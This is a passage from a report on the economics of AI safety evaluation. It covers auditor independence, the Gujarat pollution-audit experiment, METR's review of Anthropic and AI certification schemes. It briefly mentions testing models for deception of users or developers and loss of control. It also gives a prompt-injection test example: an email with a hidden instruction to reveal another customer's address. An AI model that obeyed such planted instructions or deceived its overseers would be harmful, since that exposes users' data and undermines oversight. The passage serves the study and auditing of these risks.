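| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
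| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The company with $2.5 million at stake applied the same test, which is to spend nothing if the first dollar saves less than a dollar.

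The percentages in the table look far too high by Jones's own figures. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1 per cent risk would be worth only $100,000. The cause seems to be that the calculation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. If the units matched, the first dollar spent in the main case would bring only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be nothing.

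A large budget could still be justified. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's more cautious recommendation of at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years this would cost about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would break even if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.915 per cent. In Jones's main case it would lower the risk by less than half that much. But he also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk is 5 per cent and spending reduces it as effectively as he assumes, the benefits of spending 1 per cent of GDP would be worth about twice the cost.

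The case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much the spending can reduce it. Nobody has measured either. The reduction may be easier to learn about, since researchers can at least test whether a safeguard works on current models.

### Why developers would still spend too little

Even if everyone agreed on the risk, a developer would have much less reason to reduce it than the public has. On Jones's figures of a 1 per cent risk and $10 million a life, the expected loss for about 340 million Americans is $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its shareholders' expected financial loss is $10 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of the public's. A $20 billion safety measure that removed the whole risk would cost the shareholders twice what it saved them, even though its benefit to the country would far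 exceed its cost.

Liability law does not close this gap. There would be no courts after human extinction, and after a smaller catastrophe the victims could collect only what the developer owned. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers are therefore partly judgment-proof. Unless somebody charges them for the risk in advance, such as through a premium or a tax, developers will not budget for losses beyond what they could pay.

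Competition may make matters worse. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a decade, a company that ignores the risk will look sensible 99 times out of 100, and will have saved money that its careful rivals spent. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risk, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. Other likely distortions on Trout's list include overconfident founders and safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it.

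Developers have some reasons to spend more than this arithmetic suggests. Their owners and staff would die in an extinction too, and a serious accident at one company could damage every developer's reputation. But a developer that slows down bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Gilson quotes Jones, who calls this a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in which each laboratory reasons that the others will race ahead whatever it does. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, could pay for safety research.

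Ordinary failures are different, because the customer often bears the loss and can switch to another supplier. A bank has good reason to pay to test whether an AI system leaks the bank's customer data, but much less reason to pay to test whether the same system could help someone start a pandemic, since nearly all of that loss would fall on people outside the bank.

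## What happens when the inspected company pays the inspector?

Most checkers, including UL and company auditors, charge the companies they check. The public pays nothing directly, but the checker has a reason to be lenient, because a client that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $10,000 a year from each of 100 clients and expects to keep each of them for five years. One client wants a clean report that it does not deserve. If the firm refuses, the client leaves and the firm loses $50,000 in future profit. If the firm agrees and somebody exposes the false report, half of its clients leave and it loses $2.5 million. The firm can therefore expect to make more money by agreeing if the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent.

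Reputation, lawsuits and supervisors can all keep the firm honest by making it more likely to get caught or by increasing what it loses if it does. They work less well on a firm with few clients. With only two, the firm would lose $50,000 whether it refused one client's request for leniency or agreed and got caught, so any chance of not getting caught would make leniency worthwhile.

The example leaves out two other temptations. A reputation for leniency can attract new clients, and an auditor that has already decided the result can save money by skipping the audit work.

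### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat took the state government to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. 3ie, which helped fund the research below, describes what followed in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court ordered the most polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

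The system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

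The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the reform and left the other 240 under the old rules. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 an audit, which covered the cost of doing the work properly and left a small profit.
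- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously low.

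| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the dust readings show that some auditors were still misreporting their figures. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the reformed group, so the change was not due to better auditors.

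Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

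The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution and many of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found it above ten times the limit.

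The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the auditor's work, and an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random, whatever the rechecks found.

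### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing the consulting fees as well as the audit fee if it was strict, and its auditors had to judge work that the firm had helped to design.

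Andersen as a whole had good reason to protect its name, since Enron supplied well under 1 per cent of its income of about $9 billion a year. But the Houston partners who served Enron depended on it much more heavily, and they made the decisions. The scandal ended Andersen's audit business in 2002, but this penalty for the firm's leniency came too late to help Enron's investors.

Companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the bonds are to be repaid. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank selling securities built from mortgages could ask several agencies for a provisional rating and then hire the one that offered the highest. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies each have an independent one-in-four chance of overrating a security, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them will overrate it, and the bank can publish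 that rating.

The agencies also seem to have favored their clients. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and that differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

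The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed Boeing employees to certify parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Brundage and colleagues report, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The surveys show that many of these employees did not feel independent, but they do not prove that pressure on them caused the crashes. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

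### The case for letting the client pay

Client payment has survived these scandals partly because it scales. The UL mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Companies pay a fee for each new product, so no legislature has to fund the testing.

Having the company pay also makes the inspector's access easier. A company that hires an auditor agrees to open its records and premises, and the contract can protect its secrets. An outsider the company has not hired usually needs legal powers to see as much.

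The third argument is that a good reputation is worth protecting. The history of company audit gives this some support, since American companies tended to choose auditors with many clients even before the law required an audit. There is also some evidence from Gujarat, where *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms chosen and paid by the plants they audited. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution, on average, than the rechecks found, but the best showed no bias.

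An audit firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12 per cent more for an audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also received about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired respected auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

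Reputation kept a few honest auditors in business, but it did not make the rest of the market honest. The dirtier plants did not benefit from accurate reports, so they bought cheap, lenient ones.

UL's early customers had less room to do this, because city inspectors and insurers wanted UL's label specifically. Having few competitors helps a checker resist pressure, but it is not enough on its own, as the three agencies that dominated credit rating before 2008 showed.

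### What the remedies changed

After Enron, Congress made poor audits more likely to be exposed. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients, which reduced the income a client could threaten to withdraw. Companies still pay their own auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised lax attention to detail and a box-ticking approach, so the prospect of inspection evidently has not ended poor work.

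In 2002 Congress also rejected a proposal to make companies change their auditor every few years, which three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken in favour of. Rotation reduces what an auditor can lose by offending one client. In the earlier example, a client with only one year left is worth $10,000 instead of $50,000. But the next client may also be looking for a lenient auditor, and rotation doesn't change that. Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout, and auditors there still falsified reports on a large scale. Frequent changes are also expensive where a new auditor needs a long time to understand the business.

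Assigning auditors removes the client's choice. In 2011, Italy stopped letting mayors appoint their towns' auditors and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the change broke the connections between mayors and auditors. The towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, mainly because they raised more tax. The improvement was largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, and larger where they had more expertise. This suggests a possible drawback of random assignment, which can give a town an independent auditor who knows less about its affairs. The study measured the towns' finances, which are only indirect evidence of the audits' accuracy.

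Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks, and officials were only reading the auditors' reports. Without rechecks, an auditor who takes a bribe runs little risk, so the results of the full experiment may not apply to the version the state adopted. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but did not change their rules.

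India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Under its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, a designated agency certifies and oversees auditors, who are assigned to projects at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still damage the auditors' credibility.

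A central pool of fees stops a client from openly rewarding a favourable report, but it does little if the client can still choose who receives the money. The fee must also be high enough to cover the cost of the work, or the auditor will be tempted to skip it. In a narrower reform in 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. This reduced the financial penalty for giving a harsh provisional rating, but issuers still chose which agencies to hire.

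Liability makes it more expensive for an auditor to have a bad audit exposed. It works only up to the value of what the auditor owns, and a small audit firm, like a small manufacturer, can have too little to pay the damages. Liability can also drive careful auditors away. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditors, which have far less money than the companies they examine, may refuse to audit the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee.

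### Proposals for frontier AI audits

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues borrow more from American company audit than from Gujarat.

| Remedy | What it changes | Position in the January 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Makes a bad audit more likely to come to light | Recommends one modelled on the PCAOB |
| Limits on consulting | Reduces the other income that a client can withdraw | Recommends strict separation from audit work |
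| Rotation | Reduces the value of any one client | Not among its eight main recommendations |
| Assigned auditors | Takes away the client's choice | Not among the eight; prefers standard contract terms to discourage shopping |
| Pooled or outside fees | Stops the client from paying the auditor directly | Wants progress by the end of 2026 but recommends no particular model |
| Auditor liability | Makes exposure more expensive | Recommends limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith |

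Outside money could come from sources such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or large business customers. The paper chooses none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Plans for governments to license private AI verifiers have already led to a dispute over who should hire them.

The effect of legal protection depends on who might sue. Auditors can more safely be strict if a developer can't sue them over a harsh report that lowered its share price, but leniency also becomes safer if they are protected from investors or accident victims suing over a careless clean report. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable, and they would protect only auditors who follow established good practice.

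Independence is harder to achieve because there are so few frontier developers. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers that paid equal fees would receive 20 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need other kinds of work as well. Even a low threshold for the whole firm would not have flagged Enron as a threat to its auditor's independence, so a rule would also have to cover how much the people running each audit depend on the client.

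AI evaluators also depend on developers for access, so changing who pays would not be enough to make them independent. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still soften its conclusions if it hopes to test the next model before release. It would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

Rechecking would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat. The paper suggests that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the same chemicals as the auditors, usually within days, and compared them with a numerical limit. AI auditors have no such agreed limits for most risks, so two honest auditors could examine the same model and reach different conclusions. A supervisor would then struggle to tell leniency from reasonable disagreement.

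## Who evaluates AI systems now, and who pays them?

Taxes, donations and investors' money fund much of the testing of frontier models. Business customers and the public rely on the results but rarely pay the testers. Checking products built on those models is closer to an ordinary business, in which accountants and certifiers charge a company for a document that helps it win sales.

### Institutes, non-profits and firms

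The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes before release. The government created it in 2023 from a taskforce that had £100 million of public money. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. Neither depends on developers' fees, so neither loses income by offending a developer. But both have relied on voluntary agreements to see unreleased models, and their governments can change their budgets and priorities.

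METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a division of labour with the research institute RAND, in which METR would test how well models act on their own and RAND would concentrate on misuse.

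METR now gets most of its money from donations by foundations and individuals, and it also has a small contract from the European AI Office. British taxpayers pay for some of its work through AISI. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models, so this is in effect a gift of computing. If METR had to buy them, it would need a larger budget or have to run fewer tests.

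Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded, works on standards and policy for audits but does not sell them. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, and that its donors included employees of frontier developers. METR does not accept such donations.

Companies do similar work for profit. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for signs that a model is deceiving its users or developers. It was first funded by charitable grants. In 2024, OpenAI let it test the o1 model before release. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack and how well their safeguards work. Its customers include frontier developers. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Irregular had raised $80 million at a valuation of $450 million.

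Investors have valued some companies that test quality even more highly than those that test for danger. LMArena ranks models by asking users to choose between pairs of answers. TechCrunch reported that it raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026, and that its paid evaluation service had reached annualised sales of about $30 million within four months. Developers can use such results to improve and advertise their models, but they have less commercial use for a finding that a model can help an attacker.

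Among firms from the older trades, UL Solutions, the listed company that grew out of Merrill's laboratory, tests products that contain AI. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the four largest accounting firms were developing AI assurance services. Smaller firms, such as the auditors Schellman and Aprio, already assess clients against published AI standards.

| Supplier | Examples | Main work | Who pays |
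|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | AISI, CAISI | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | Taxpayers |
| Non-profits | METR, Transluce | Tests, reviews of developers' claims, research tools | Donors and governments; METR also gets free tokens from developers |
| Specialist firms | Apollo Research, Irregular | Tests for deception and hacking | Investors, grants and developers' fees |
| Consultants | Accenture | Evaluation from inside a developer | The developer |
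| Accountants and certifiers | Schellman, Aprio, UL Solutions | Audits and tests against published standards | The company that wants the certificate |
| Security software companies | Palo Alto Networks, Check Point | Tools that block attacks and control staff use of AI | Companies that use AI |

These groups overlap. The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues has authors from AVERI, METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so some of the people urging frontier developers to accept audits work for organisations that could supply them. They have an interest in the proposal, as the boiler insurers who advised Parliament did, but that doesn't make it wrong, since they also know the work best.

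Larger companies have begun to buy specialists in AI security and testing. In 2025, two sellers of general security software bought AI security start-ups: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera. Gartner expects more such deals. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications for weaknesses. If the deal closes, companies that use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' will be using a test that OpenAI owns.

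### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows what an outside evaluator can and cannot obtain. METR mainly wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build models faster, the company and everyone else have less time to prepare for each new one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an evaluation that METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's time. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

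METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get the kind of access employees have. Six METR staff got Anthropic equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

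In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

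When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Much of this uncertainty did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the statement that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

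Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A second evaluator would still need access from Anthropic to repeat the work.

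Even so, the public learned something it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied research was going 1.97 times as fast, and thought it would have been more informative to call the result roughly two than less than two.

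METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a safety question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date, so it was useful as a check on Anthropic's judgement but came too late to be a condition of putting the models into use.

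An earlier review seems to have prompted a correction, though again after release. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because Opus 4.6 was already in public use, METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had reported otherwise. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

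SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside.

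The November reports, published after the essay, weaken its strongest claim. METR said publicly that Anthropic's figures could have been clearer and that the company might have missed a warning sign. An evaluator that only wanted to please would have left out both criticisms. But the objection about authority stands, because METR could publish a disagreement but Anthropic remained free to ignore it.

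### Accenture as a paid evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic also chose a much larger evaluator and agreed to pay it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to place evaluators from Faculty inside Anthropic. Faculty is a specialist AI firm that the consulting company Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026. The evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as Anthropic intends. They may also follow training and safety decisions as they happen. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

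If they keep to that, Anthropic's share alone will average $200 million a year. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work, so Accenture could do far more checking if it can find people with the skill. The investment covers building capacity, so it may not all be fees.

Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also said that funding should come from a pool or from government, but that it would pay directly because neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

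Because Accenture is a user, it is not a third party as the international standards define the term. Being a user may help, since Accenture would suffer if the tool were unreliable, but its business also benefits from confidence in Claude.

Anthropic's fees are unlikely to make Accenture as a whole dependent on it. Even if Accenture received all of the $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron supplied a similarly small share of Andersen's income, and the partners in Houston still depended on it. The evaluators at Faculty could depend on Anthropic in the same way. In its October update, Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but it did not apply a published limit on fees. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises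 in biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, so Accenture and METR may not be its only outside evaluators for long.

### Certificates for companies that sell AI products

Most companies that sell AI products build on somebody else's model instead of training a frontier model themselves. Their customers want to know whether the finished product is safe to connect to their data. There are now three competing kinds of document meant to answer that question.

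ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, a company that sells software to help hospitals read scans, for example, must decide which products the certificate will cover, make named people responsible for them, assess the risks to patients and others, choose controls and check that staff follow them. An outside certifier examines the company's records and interviews its staff. The certifier might confirm that the company tests its software every month and investigates errors, but it would not measure how often the software misses a tumour.

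Large companies already hold the certificate. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Certifiers issue the certificates separately, and the public totals are too unreliable to show how many companies have one. The number of certifiers is growing. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio, an American accounting and advisory firm, gained accreditation in July 2026.

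AIUC-1, a newer standard that applies to individual AI agents, was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI products. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society, and includes tests of the agent itself. For example, a tester might send a customer-service agent an email with a hidden instruction to reveal another customer's address, to see whether the agent obeys. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, the automation company UiPath's certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which suits a fast-changing technology but means that certificates from different dates may rest on different requirements.

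At least five companies were publicly known to hold AIUC-1 certification by November 2026. The voice company ElevenLabs, which had helped write the standard, and Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent, joined UiPath in the first half of the year. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in May that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors, had been certified. The financial software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Four of the five presented themselves, or were described, as the first in their category. Being first is a selling point only while competitors lack the certificate, which suggests that the standard is still at an early stage. Other companies may hold the certificate but have attracted no coverage.

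Outside auditors assess the product, but AIUC issues the certificate and decides who may carry out the assessments. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor, and it later assessed Fieldguide. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and awards the certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do these jobs, and accreditation bodies such as UKAS check the certifiers. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, and no comparable outside body checks its decisions. It would have a strong reason to be strict if it had to pay when a certified agent failed, but whether it has to pay depends on who bears the losses under the insurance it arranges.

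In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute, lent AIUC some of its authority by launching a joint offering with it. The two organisations call the offering the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

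SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. A SOC 2 report covers the supplier's general security controls, but it does not test whether the supplier's AI agent will give private data to a stranger. AIUC-1 tests the agent, but a safe agent offers little protection if an intruder can directly access the database behind it.

| Scheme | What the checker examines | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Holders include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; no reliable total |
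| AIUC-1 | How a particular AI agent behaves, and the controls around it | At least five named companies |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over security and related matters | Common among software suppliers; no public register |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The company's controls and its AI agent | Launched in October 2026, too recently for a reliable count |

Accountants already sell SOC 2 reports to thousands of software companies, so they can offer the AI part to customers they know. The AI part inherits SOC 2's weaknesses. The AICPA announced the joint offering five months after warning its reviewers about identical SOC 2 reports. Later in October it proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports. The new criteria may be better, but they will not help much if an auditor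 signs a standard template without checking it.

### How large is the market?

No published figure measures spending on independent AI evaluation alone. The two best-known estimates measure different things.

The British figure of £1.01 billion for 2024 is gross value added, which is roughly the firms' sales minus what they spend on goods and services from other businesses. DSIT estimates that the 524 firms employed 12,572 people, or about 24 each. The 84 specialists contributed an average of about £4.3 million each. The total excludes charities, universities and non-profit research institutes, so it would not include a British equivalent of METR.

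The government has published two forecasts of the market's size in 2035, based on different assumptions, so the second is not simply an upgrade of the first. DSIT's 2024 report forecast £6.53 billion if the market kept growing at its recent rate, even with many barriers still in place. The 2025 roadmap forecast more than £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down. From the 2024 starting point, the lower forecast requires growth of about 18 per cent a year and the higher one about 30 per cent. Neither measures what firms have sold since 2024.

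Gartner expects spending on software that protects the use of AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

| Type of software | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security, which protects products built on models | $508m | $851m |
| AI usage control, which limits how staff use AI tools | $433m | $749m |
| AI governance platforms, which help to track systems and rules | $275m | $462m |
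| AI gateways, which manage traffic between applications and models | $251m | $429m |
| Other | $1,368m | $2,292m |
| Total | $2,835m | $4,783m |

Governance platforms are the closest of these to assurance, but they make up about a tenth of the total and mostly help companies keep their own records. Almost half of the money falls under "other", so it is hard to tell from the total what customers are buying. The forecast is good evidence that companies will pay to protect themselves from attacks on their AI systems, but not that they will pay an outsider to judge whether a model is safe for other people.

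These sums are small beside the money going into AI. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. Gartner's figure for 2026 is about 0.4 per cent of that.

The ratio is only rough. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. That figure covers four companies, while Gartner counts software purchases by organisations worldwide. Neither figure includes the salaries of developers' own safety teams, which may do more testing than all outside evaluators combined. A low ratio also does not prove that spending is too low, because a cheap test can be enough for an expensive machine, as boiler inspection showed.

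### Paying customers and goodwill

Demand from ordinary businesses is still weak. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, used in DSIT's 2024 report, only 44 per cent felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. While 98 per cent knew of risk assessments and 94 per cent knew of performance testing, only 35 per cent knew of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. DSIT's economic analysis found that most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputation and might not see its other benefits. People working in the field also described weak demand in interviews with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

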